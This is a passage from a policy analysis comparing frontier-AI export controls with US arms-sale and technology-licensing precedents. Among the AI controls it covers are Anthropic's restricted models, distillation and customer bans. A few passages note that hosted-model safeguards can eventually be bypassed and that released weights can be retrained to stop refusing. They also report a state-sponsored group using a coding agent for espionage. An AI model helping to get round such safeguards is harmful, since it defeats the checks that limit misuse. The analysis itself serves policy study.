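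However, the defence covers less than the letter did. It shows that the known findings added little to what others could already do, but not that Fable 5 would never reveal more. Anthropic considers perfect safeguards impossible at present and expects that someone will eventually find a general way around any provider's safeguards. The argument cannot apply to Mythos 5, because Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

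A comparative rule for hosted models therefore has to specify whether officials should compare a model's capability with its safeguards working or with them bypassed. With its safeguards working, Fable 5 looked similar to models already on the market. If a determined state can get past them, the relevant capability is that of Mythos 5, which was well ahead of those models. Fable 5 eventually returned to users everywhere while Mythos 5 stayed with approved organisations, which is roughly the outcome a comparative test would have produced if officials had trusted the safeguards.

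Anthropic has since proposed a system for rating the severity of safeguard failures, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On one of its four criteria, a failure scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do what the failure makes possible. The 4E091 clause uses the same reasoning but compares training compute instead of actual capability.

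### A threshold that only the government can see

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as not wanting such a process to become "the long-term default". The company described the limited preview as the best route to a wider release in the following weeks. No formal order required the preview, but the letter sent to Anthropic two weeks earlier was still in force for Fable 5.

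The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds, the covered models or the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. If that description is accurate, the threshold is relative to the best existing model and should rise as models improve, unless "today" means August 2026. In that case the threshold is fixed, and within a year or so it might cover quite ordinary products.

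Keeping the tests secret can be justified, since developers can't train their models on tests they haven't seen. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, because a company can't plan a foreign launch around a limit it doesn't know. The order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, which helps the developer but not its customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this approach with the European Union's, where a published law gives the AI Office the power to demand access to models.

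The framework is also much less useful against foreign developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it does not restrict open models after release, and that it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to seek that goodwill.

### How far each kind of access can be withdrawn

An exporter can choose a middle course between handing over weights and refusing all access by offering a hosted model late or in a reduced version. Chicago Policy Review expects American policy to move in this direction, with different countries receiving different versions of the same system. Close allies would then bargain for better models and shorter delays. A similar arrangement existed in July 2026, when anyone in a supported country could use Fable 5 but only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5.

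| Form of transfer | What the provider can withdraw | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Updates and support | The whole model, which it can alter and copy |
| Full hosted access | All future use, within hours | Past answers, and any model trained on them |
| Delayed hosted access | All future use | Answers from an older model |
| Reduced hosted version | All future use, or a single capability | Answers within the permitted range |

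A reduced version gives the most precise control to the provider, who can block one kind of request and leave the rest of the service running. Anthropic did this when it restored Fable 5, but the new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. A reduced version is only as secure as its filters, because the customer is still using a system with the full capability.

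A delay avoids that weakness because the customer never gets access to the newest model. It also suits a comparative rule, since officials can set it in months. In the invented example, the leader scores 100 points and the rival 84, and each gains 2 points a month. If the leader offers the rival only models at least six months old, the best of them scores 88, two months ahead of the rival's own. With an eight-month delay, the best model on offer scores 84 and is no better than the rival's own.

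A delay also affects allies if the rival publishes its weights, because an ally can then download the 84-point model for free. A release late enough to give the rival nothing new would also give the ally nothing new. The exporter could set a shorter delay for allies, but it would have to trust them to keep the rival from using their accounts. With the best open-weight models only months behind in 2026, the range of useful delays is narrow.

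### How capability passes through a model's answers

In distillation, a developer improves its own model by collecting a very large number of answers from a stronger model and training its own to produce similar ones. Each answer reveals very little, but together they show how the stronger model handles a whole class of problems. The developer can do this without seeing the stronger model's weights, the numbers that produce its answers, because it copies only the model's behaviour.

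This makes hosted access less revocable than it appears. Just Security argues that debates about chips and weights have obscured the separate problem of controlling outputs. If IFP is right that distillation roughly halves the lead the United States would otherwise get from its computing power, the losses through outputs are large. They also build up gradually, so they couldn't be traced to any single sale or licence.

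A developer that distills a provider's model still needs computing power and a reasonably good model of its own to start from, and it learns little about skills the provider blocks. The provider can also watch for customers whose use looks more like data collection than ordinary work, although a customer that spreads its requests over many accounts is harder to spot. For a comparative rule, the amount of access may therefore matter as much as its level. A hundred employees asking questions about their work would transfer far less capability than an automated system that put millions of questions to the same model.

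### Developers' own bans, and Chinese controls

American developers restricted Chinese customers before the government did. In June 2024 OpenAI told users it would begin blocking API access from countries where it did not offer the service, including China. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer use a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, to get access.

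These bans are absolute because they depend on location or ownership, regardless of what the model can do. A Chinese-owned company cannot buy an old American model even if a better Chinese one is free to download. The refusal costs the developer revenue and probably denies the customer very little, unless the old model is still better at some particular skill.

Bans on customers also depend on knowing who the customer is. In September 2025, the month of Anthropic's new policy, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group used the AI for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group got access, but Anthropic could detect the campaign because it hosted the model. If the group had run downloaded weights, no provider could have noticed.

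China has some legal power to limit exports of its own AI. In August 2020 it added technologies such as personalised recommendation and interactive AI interfaces to its list of restricted exports, so companies need permission to transfer them. Chinese developers have still published advanced language models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and alter it, and in July Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3 within days of its launch.

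A stricter Chinese policy would affect American thresholds too. Under a rule like 4E091, the American limit rises when a Chinese company publishes a stronger model, so Beijing could hold the limit down by keeping its best models closed. It would then lose the foreign influence that open models bring, which it seems to value more at the moment than a lower American limit.

### How allies reacted

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that these users had no contractual remedy. Soon afterwards, at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

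The directive also conflicted with American trade policy. The administration had a programme to promote exports of American AI, and an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American products. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, sees the same conflict and calls for a more coherent and transparent policy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause pushes developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind.

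These are predictions by people who mostly disliked the directive, and there is little evidence yet of customers leaving because of it. RUSI, a London defence think tank, cites a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industrial coalition, including BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But RUSI was writing only weeks after the letter and described both as recent announcements, so the directive can at most have strengthened plans already under way.

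Allies also have few good alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China account for about 90% of the relevant computing power. Many national projects start from a foreign open-weight model. According to National Law Review, the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main model to a Qwen base. A country that builds on Qwen holds the weights, so it no longer has to worry about an American official cutting off its access, but it still relies on a Chinese company for the next version.

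Most allies' realistic options are probably to bargain for more reliable access to American models or to accept a somewhat weaker open model. Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington tell allies what determines the level of capability they receive, when it may restrict their access and how they are protected from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on sharing access. Such an agreement could have kept allied hospitals, banks and governments from losing the service on a Friday evening in June 2026, though it would have made little difference to China.

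### The position in December 2026

As of early December, no published American rule appears to have set a general limit on which countries' citizens could use a hosted model. The June controls and 4E091 were no longer in effect, and BIS's November regulation covers access to chips rather than models. The main published restrictions on foreign users were the developers' own terms, which exclude China and some other countries.

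Access to the least restricted models depended on negotiation. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including foreign ones. The framework may contain further limits, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

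On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports milestones on audits, board reviews and internal controls, but none on foreign customers. Commerce can still send another letter. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in July that BIS had ways to restrict the models of developers who stayed outside the June order's voluntary process.

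## How arms-sale rules have applied the standard of a military edge

The American controls on AI models compared training compute or set no published standard. American law on arms sales to the Middle East comes closer to a full comparative threshold. It names a protected party, Israel, and since 2008 it has required officials to determine that each large sale to another state in the region will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge". Sherman's *How a Saudi F-35 deal could impinge on Israel’s strategic edge* traces the policy of preserving that edge to the years after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when American officials wanted to sell weapons to Arab partners while ensuring that Israel could defend itself.

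### The 2008 definition

The US *Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008* defines Israel's military edge as the ability to "counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from a state, a possible coalition or a non-state group, "while sustaining minimal damages and casualties". Israel must be able to do this with superior equipment "possessed in sufficient quantity", including weapons, intelligence systems and communications systems.

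The definition covers both the result of a war and the means of winning it. Israel would not have the edge if it could win only by accepting heavy losses, or only because it had more soldiers. Officials measure the edge against the worst coalition they consider credible, so a sale to one state can matter because of who might fight beside it. The definition excludes nuclear threats.

The president must continuously assess the military edge, in a way that allows comparison between years, and use the assessment when reviewing arms sales to the region. In June 2009, President Obama delegated this task to the secretary of state, in coordination with the secretary of defense. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires a report to two congressional committees every four years, and a 2014 amendment added a re-evaluation halfway between reports.

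Each time the executive branch certifies a proposed sale to another Middle Eastern country, it must separately determine that the sale "will not adversely affect" Israel's military edge. For major equipment, the 2014 amendments also require it to explain in detail how the sale would change the regional balance, how Israel could respond, and what new capabilities or American assurances Israel might need.

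### What the law leaves open

The law doesn't specify how to measure the edge. Officials could count aircraft, simulate wars or rely on the judgement of experienced officers, and the results might differ considerably. Officials must also decide whether a friendly buyer counts as a threat. If they judge that Saudi Arabia would never fight Israel, even a large sale to Saudi Arabia might not count as reducing Israel's edge.

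The size of the margin is unclear too. Suppose Israel would lose 10 aircraft defeating a coalition today, and a sale to one of the coalition's members would raise that to 14. The words "adversely affect" seem to rule out any erosion of the edge, which would forbid the sale. But the definition of the edge works like a minimum lead, so officials could approve the sale if they considered 14 losses "minimal". In practice they seem to apply something like a minimum lead, since a ban on any erosion would have stopped many of the fighter sales that went ahead.

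Congress also set no period for the comparison. A fighter can stay in service for decades, and its owner's government may change in that time, as Iran's did in 1979 after the Shah had bought American F-14s. The law requires no independent review of the reports sent to the two committees, and Israel has no formal veto.

Sales too small to require notice to Congress do not require a determination either. The continuous assessment is supposed to inform these sales too, so officials can consider their combined effect, but the law does not limit that effect.

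### AWACS aircraft for Saudi Arabia

The best-known dispute over Israel's edge came before the statute. In 1978 the Carter administration persuaded Congress to accept the sale of 60 F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia, partly by assuring senators that it had no plans to supply equipment that would make the jets more dangerous. This equipment included extra fuel tanks, the newest Sidewinder missiles and AWACS aircraft, which use a large radar to detect and direct other aircraft over long distances. In 1981 President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia all three.

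Israel objected that Saudi Arabia could use AWACS surveillance planes to watch the Israeli air force. President Reagan responded by setting conditions on their use. Saudi Arabia would have to share the planes' data with the United States, and would need American consent to share it with anyone else or to fly the planes outside Saudi borders.

The House voted 301 to 111 to block the sale, but the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the only concurrent resolution against an arms sale that reached a floor vote in both chambers. The first aircraft arrived in 1986, after Reagan certified that Saudi Arabia met the conditions.

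No statute set a test, so senators could weigh Israel's security against relations with Saudi Arabia however they liked. But Congress had more power to stop a sale then than now. In 1981 it could block one with a resolution passed by a simple majority in each chamber. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such resolutions to bypass the president, so a resolution now needs two-thirds of each chamber to survive a veto. The House's 1981 vote would have met that standard, but the Senate's fell far short.

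### The F-35 offer to the United Arab Emirates

In November 2020, less than two months after the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an agreement to normalise relations with Israel, the first Trump administration notified Congress that it planned to sell the UAE up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters for $10.4 billion. In the notice, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2020), the administration acknowledged that the sale "will alter the regional military balance".

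The printed notice does not mention Israel, so officials presumably sent the determination about Israel's military edge separately. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said publicly that the sale was consistent with the commitment to preserve that edge. That could be true even if the aircraft greatly strengthened the UAE against Iran, because Israel might still have been able to win any war with few losses.

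Israel's leaders had said in October that they would not oppose the sale, because the United States was improving Israel's own capabilities. In December the Senate narrowly rejected attempts to block the package.

Officials considered the sale of F-35s to the UAE compatible with Israel's military edge, but it failed over concern that the technology might leak to China, America's own rival. *Would the F-35 Address Saudi Arabia’s Air Defense Gaps?*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, describes how the Biden administration told Congress it would proceed but worried about the UAE's ties with China. The two governments could not agree on safeguards for the aircraft's technology, and the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021.

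### The F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia

President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, and the State Department approved the possible sale on 17 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US approves sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* lists 48 aircraft, 49 engines and related equipment for about $24.3 billion. The department said the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region", according to *Trump administration okays sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel.

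In 2020 the department had predicted the opposite for a sale of almost the same number of F-35s to the UAE. The predictions may differ because Saudi Arabia already had a large modern air force, so 48 aircraft might change its strength by a smaller proportion. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 may also have changed the balance. Or officials may have chosen the wording to avoid controversy. A one-line statement about the balance is weak evidence of what a sale will do without the analysis behind it.

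The 2008 law requires a separate determination about Israel's ability to defeat threats, while the September statement covers the whole region and names no protected state. American officials said in November 2025 that a formal review of Israel's edge would have to come before the sale was final, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The September statement doesn't include that review's findings.

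The Saudi F-35s should be less capable than Israel's. Israel may fit its own weapons and radar-jamming equipment to its F-35s without American approval for each change. The United States would probably offer Israel the AIM-260, a new air-to-air missile with a range of more than 120 miles, but Saudi Arabia is unlikely to receive it. American officials can also limit the Saudi version through its software.

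Israel's lead in numbers is less reassuring. The Saudi fleet would be almost as large as Israel's present fleet of 50, according to i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Israel plans to expand to at least 75, which would give it about 1.6 F-35s for each Saudi one, but The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal* reports that it is struggling to pay for additional squadrons.

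The Israeli Air Force had warned political leaders in 2025 that the sale would undermine its air superiority, and Israel National News' *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF's military edge* (2026) reported that the defence establishment still opposed it after the approval. One Israeli official was less worried, telling the news site Walla that the air force's advantage lay mainly in its people. *US approves $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (Weiss, 2026) reported that Israel had also hoped the United States would make the sale conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel. A normalisation agreement might reduce the threat from the aircraft, but it would not reduce their capability if relations later broke down.

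American opponents of the sale focused on China. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned internally that Beijing could use its ties with Saudi Arabia to gain access to F-35 technology, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, opposed the sale for that reason. The law on Israel's military edge does not cover this risk because the harm would be to the United States.

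Senator Rand Paul introduced a resolution to block the sale on 24 September. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports that the resolution stayed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and that the 30-day review period ended on 17 October without a vote. The administration can now sign a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* explains that Congress could still pass an ordinary law to stop or change the sale any time before delivery. It would probably need to override a veto to do so.

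### Whether anyone has formally refused a sale

There is no publicly known case in which officials formally refused a sale because they could not make the determination about Israel's edge or because the regional balance would change. The UAE notice shows that they may predict such a change and still recommend the sale. Congress has never blocked a sale with a resolution of disapproval.

The standard may still have effects that this record doesn't show. Officials make the determination only for sales that the executive branch already wants to notify Congress of. If they expect a request to fail, they can discourage the buyer, leave the request unanswered or offer something weaker, and Congress never receives a notice. Saudi Arabia had long sought the F-35 before Trump agreed to sell it. These quiet refusals may be the law's largest effect, but they often have several causes and outsiders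 can't count them.

For the sales that do reach Congress, the standard seems to influence the terms more than the decision to sell. Officials almost always determine that a sale meets the standard, but having to make that determination gives them a reason to change the sale until they can defend it.

### How officials make a sale compatible with the edge

Selling a weaker version is the most direct way to preserve a military edge, but the history of Saudi Arabia's F-15s suggests that the restrictions may not last. By 1981, the United States was offering equipment that the Carter administration had no plans to sell in 1978. Something similar happened with the F-15SA, a more advanced model. In October 2010, the Defense Department notified Congress of a plan to sell 84 of them and upgrade 70 older aircraft. To reassure Israel, American officials reportedly left out long-range missiles that the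 aircraft could fire from a safe distance.

In October 2013 the department proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 650 such missiles for the same fleet, along with 973 glide weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Proposed Saudi, UAE Munitions Sales* reports. The first F-15SAs did not arrive until 2016, so the restriction had ended before Saudi Arabia had the aircraft. The strategic situation had changed in the meantime, and Israel had also received offers of new equipment. But a government that approves a sale because the product lacks certain capabilities should expect the buyer to ask for them later.

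Delayed delivery gives the protected state time to adapt. Israel has been the only Middle Eastern state with the F-35 for several years, and the first Saudi aircraft are about five years away. In that time Israel can train more pilots, develop its own equipment and study how to detect a stealth aircraft. Production queues and training cause much of the delay, so officials don't have to defend a deliberate restriction to obtain it.

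Officials can also approve fewer aircraft than the buyer wants, or spread deliveries over many years. This helps if the danger depends on how many aircraft can fly at once. It does little to protect secrets, because a rival's intelligence service may need access to only one aircraft.

Under the fourth method, a compensating sale, the exporter gives the protected state something better. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the 2010 proposal to sell F-15s to Saudi Arabia came less than two weeks after Israel agreed to buy 20 F-35s. After the 2026 approval, Israeli officials planned to ask for weapons that the United States had refused to sell them, including bunker-busting munitions, autonomous strike systems and drone swarms. They also wanted the United States to participate in the Arrow 4 and Arrow 5 missile-defence systems.

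Compensation can preserve Israel's lead while making the whole region better armed. It also gives Israel a reason to object even to sales it expects to go ahead, since objecting may win it new weapons. One exception to the exporter's usual restraint can then lead to another. The protected state must also be able to absorb what it receives. An offer of more F-35s does not restore the balance if Israel can't afford to buy and operate them.

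### Two other ways to word the limit

Two earlier American commitments tied arms sales to different reference points. One was the general policy on conventional arms that President Carter announced in May 1977. The other was the US-China joint communiqué of 17 August 1982, which dealt only with Taiwan.

| Standard | Reference point | What officials must judge | Effect of later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
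| 2008 edge law | The worst credible threat to Israel | Whether Israel could still win with small losses | Improvements in Israel's forces can allow larger sales |
| 1977 policy | Weapons already in the region | Whether a new weapon would add significantly to combat capability | Each introduction can open the way to similar sales |
| 1982 communiqué | US sales to Taiwan since 1979 | Whether quality or quantity exceeds the past level | The limit stays fixed and then falls |

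Under Carter's policy, the United States would not be the first supplier to introduce newly developed weapons that created a "new or significantly higher combat capability" in a region. The policy aimed to keep a whole region from moving to a higher level of armament, rather than to protect a particular state. Once any supplier had introduced a weapon, the rule no longer stopped the United States from selling something similar in that region. Read literally, it would not have barred the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia once Israel had them.

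The policy also barred companies from developing or significantly modifying advanced weapons solely for export, which ruled out some of the weaker versions officials now use to protect Israel's edge. Unlike the edge law, it led to well-known refusals. In 1977 the administration declined to sell A-7 attack aircraft to Pakistan and F-18L fighters to Iran, although with Pakistan it was also worried about nuclear weapons.

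But Carter's policy had wide exceptions. It exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and allowed him to make further exceptions. He also promised to honour American responsibilities for Israel's security. In July 1977 he proposed selling AWACS aircraft to Iran, which would have brought a powerful new capability to the Gulf. He relaxed the restriction on export models in January 1980, and Reagan replaced the policy in July 1981.

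In the 1982 communiqué, the United States said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed, "either in qualitative or in quantitative terms", their level in the years since it established diplomatic relations with China in 1979. It also said it intended to reduce the sales gradually. The limit depends on past American sales, however strong China or Taiwan becomes. It is therefore an incomplete comparison of capabilities, closer to an absolute threshold with no written figure.

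A limit on quality is hard to keep when old weapons go out of production, because the nearest available replacement for a 1979 fighter, for example, will probably be better. Quantity is easier to count, but American officials measured it in dollars and adjusted the starting level for inflation, so China could dispute the result.

The same day, Reagan signed a secret memorandum that made the reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful solution and directed that Taiwan's defensive capability *relative to China's* be maintained. Under the memorandum, a Chinese military build-up could require the United States to sell Taiwan more and better weapons, although the published limit made no allowance for one. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan, after China had bought advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia. China called the sale a violation of the communiqué,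 and Bush's government defended it as a way to preserve the balance. The United States did not publish the memorandum until 2019.

Of the three texts, the edge law has the best reference point for a government that wants to protect a particular state, because it requires comparing current forces. The 1977 wording is easier to apply, since officials can usually find out whether a type of weapon is already in a region. If that test were applied to AI, open releases would loosen it, as they would have loosened the January 2025 rule on model weights. A limit fixed at the level of past sales, as in the communiqué, would probably be obsolete within a year or two.

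### Which methods could work for software

The F-35 is a useful precedent because one country's aircraft can differ from another's partly in their software. The buyer also continues to depend on the supplier. According to the notice for the UAE sale, a centre in the United States gives foreign customers the means to update their electronic-warfare databases. An air force that loses this service keeps its aircraft, but they will gradually become less able to recognise new radars and missiles.

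Weaker versions of AI models could work in much the same way if the provider hosts them and gives different countries different levels of access. A buyer that received the weights could train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer would therefore have to supply a model that never acquired the dangerous skill, and even then the buyer could try to add it.

Officials could easily set a delay for exporting software, but they would find it hard to sustain. An F-35 buyer waits years for a factory to build the aircraft, while a developer can send a finished model anywhere in minutes. Officials would therefore have to impose the entire delay themselves and defend it against every customer who wanted the newer version. A wait as long as Saudi Arabia's would also leave the buyer with a model that hardly anyone still used.

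Limiting the number of units sold does not work for model weights, because the buyer can copy them. For a hosted model, a limit on requests would serve the same purpose as a limit on the number of aircraft sold.

Compensating transfers are easier with software than with aircraft. If an American company sold a model to one state, it could give a threatened ally a better one the same day, without the ally having to wait for a factory or spend years training pilots. For cyber defence, even a few weeks of earlier access might let the ally repair its software before the other state could look for flaws. This could prevent the three-party problem, in which a sale leaves the exporter well ahead but puts an ally behind.

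Compensation is much less useful when the exporter is also the protected party, as in most American AI rules. The United States cannot compensate itself with a model it already has. It can keep a better model at home, but this preserves its lead only while that model remains better and secret. Compensation also adds places from which weights could leak, and a leak to the rival would cancel the benefit.

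None of the four methods solves the problem of updates. An official may approve a hosted model after testing it, and the provider may then improve it several times before the next review. Arms law partly addresses this problem. If the United States upgrades a major weapon before delivery beyond the level described to Congress, the president must report the change, and a large enough upgrade requires a new certification. An AI rule could likewise require new tests whenever an update raised a model's score in a named domain by more than a set amount. To catch a series of small improvements, officials would have to measure the increase from the version they approved, not from the previous update.

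## How open-ended standards in technology licensing have been applied

American law on civilian technology with military uses is vaguer than the law on arms sales, which names a protected state and describes what its forces must be able to do. Officials must stop exports that would add too much to another country's strength, but the law doesn't specify how much is too much or what to compare it with. Since 1979, officials have relied on almost the same wording both to allow sales to China and to block them.

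### The main phrases and where they come from

| Phrase | Legal source | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|
| "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, policy statement | How much the export would add |
| "detrimental to the national security of the United States" | The same sentence | Whether the added strength would harm the United States |
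| "qualitative military superiority of the United States" | The same policy statement | Whether American forces would stay better |
| "essential to the national security of the United States" | The same Act, section 1758 | Which new technologies to control |
| "regional stability" | Export Administration Regulations | Whether to license advanced AI chips, among other goods |

Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the first two phrases form a single test, which an export meets only if it contributes significantly to a country's military potential and harms American security as a result. An advanced computer might strengthen Britain's forces as much as China's, but only the sale to China would normally meet the second condition. The Export Administration Act of 1979, in the text published by GovInfo, used nearly the same sentence.

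The "qualitative military superiority" standard comes closest to a comparative threshold because it specifies the United States as the protected party, but it doesn't specify a rival, a way to measure superiority, or how large the margin must be.

The policy statement also gives officials aims that can conflict. They must consider the effect on the American economy, keep American companies competitive and limit controls that only the United States imposes on goods widely available abroad. A final paragraph lets them use their powers only to further *all* the listed objectives. Since a chip sale to China may both help American companies and weaken American military superiority, officials can cite the statement to justify either approving or refusing it.

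### Who decides, and who can object

The Act leaves these judgements to the president, who acts mainly through the Commerce Department. When other departments dispute a licence, the Commerce official who chairs the first review committee normally decides after hearing them. The two higher bodies decide by vote. None of them has to define "significant". One department may object to the buyer and another to the product, and the vote decides only whether the sale goes ahead.

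The biggest decisions may start higher up this ladder. For example, BIS issued its H200 rule five weeks after President Trump announced the policy.

Courts have little say because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, as an Anthropic customer did in June 2026. But it usually can't ask a judge to decide that a chip's contribution to China's military was not significant. A company that needs BIS's approval for future sales also has reason not to sue the agency.

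The Act also keeps licence applications confidential. Without published decisions, exporters can't learn how officials have interpreted the phrases, so the phrases have become little more precise in more than four decades of use.

### CoCom's treatment of China

CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War, had to apply open-ended standards to two communist powers that were hostile to each other. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, CoCom's members in the early 1980s were Japan and all of NATO except Iceland and Spain. They kept common lists of controlled goods and normally made exceptions only if every member agreed.

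The United States began to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1980 it moved China out of the export-control group that included the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Reagan administration adopted a "two-times" policy, under which officials would generally approve goods for China at up to twice the technical level they had accepted for the Soviet Union before the invasion.

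The two-times policy was an unusual comparative rule because it based the permitted level on what a third country had once been able to buy, rather than on China's or America's capability. The rule was easy to apply to a computer's speed but harder to apply to a product with several specifications, since doubling all of them might make the product far more than twice as useful. Because the reference point was fixed in the past, the permitted level fell further behind ordinary commercial products every year.

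In 1983 the United States replaced it with three zones:

- **Green:** Commerce would routinely approve goods below published technical limits, usually without sending the application to other departments.
- **Intermediate:** Officials would review more advanced goods case by case.
- **Red:** Officials would probably refuse the most advanced goods, especially those that would directly help China with nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare or a few other military missions.

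CoCom followed in 1985 with a "green line" covering 27 categories of goods. Below that line, each government could approve sales to China on its own and notify the others. This saved the committee much work, because China accounted for most of its requests for exceptions.

Officials raised the limits because they wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, not because they had found that China's army was weaker than they had thought. That aim affected what they considered "detrimental" to American security. They could still approve a computer that contributed significantly to Chinese military research if its main effect was to worry Soviet leaders.

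Policy changed again after the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, although China's military capability had not jumped. President George H. W. Bush stopped supporting further relaxation for China in CoCom, and Congress wrote that position into law in February 1990, subject to a presidential waiver. CoCom's members kept most of the favourable treatment they had already granted China, but in 1990 and 1991 they relaxed controls on Eastern Europe and shortened the common lists, so China lost much of its advantage over other communist countries. CoCom closed in 1994.

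China's treatment therefore followed its relations with Washington more closely than it followed any measured gap. But the green zone shows that a government can combine an open standard with published figures. Exporters knew which products would pass, and officials kept discretion over the difficult ones.

### Emerging and foundational technologies

The 2018 Act aimed to control new technologies before they spread. Section 1758, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires several departments to work together on an ongoing basis to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018) explains that officials may draw on public and classified information.

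Congress told officials to weigh three factors: how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. These are sensible elements of a comparison, but the Act sets no minimum lead over foreign versions. It also does not rank a technology that is five years ahead and easy to control against one that is one year ahead and hard to control.

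The Act also does not define "emerging" or "foundational". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* adds that the Act neither requires BIS to define them nor explains how to tell them apart. Section 1758 requires public comment, which is an exception to the usual rule. BIS asked for comment on 14 broad categories, including AI and machine learning, in November 2018, and on foundational technologies in August 2020. It did not produce a general definition from either request.

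BIS instead controlled narrow items, one or a few at a time, and critics complained about the pace. In May 2022 it proposed controls on four marine toxins. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022) reports that in the same document BIS said it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and refer to all of them by their section number in the Act. The distinction had caused years of argument but had no legal effect, since the Act treats both kinds alike.

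The main problem for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was deciding which systems mattered, and defining the two words would not have solved it. A regulator can describe a toxin exactly, but "machine learning" covers spam filters as well as frontier models, and a control on the whole category would be absurd. According to the bureau's *Emerging Technology Division*, its staff now assess American leadership and foreign availability for each item they identify. This assessment is comparative, but BIS does not publish how large a lead makes a technology essential.

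When the government restricted AI chips in October 2022, it mainly used its general powers and set technical limits. Commerce relied partly on section 1758 for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and the letter had no published technical limit.

### What changed between the H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 export limits. The department agreed that summer to let sales resume, and in August it approved licences on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment.

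| Decision | Capability gap | New public evidence | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence for the H20 | Same chip as in 2023 | Growing value of memory bandwidth for reasoning models | Rising tariffs between the two countries |
| Summer 2025: H20 allowed | Little time for change | None that explains a reversal | Talks on rare-earth magnets, and the 15% payment |
| December 2025: H200 allowed | A chip with 6.7 times the H20's processing performance | High but disputed estimates of Huawei's output | The 25% payment |

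The April decision has a reasonable technical explanation, because the H20's high memory bandwidth had become more valuable. An official who had considered the chip harmless in 2023 could have changed their mind without pressure from a trade negotiator.

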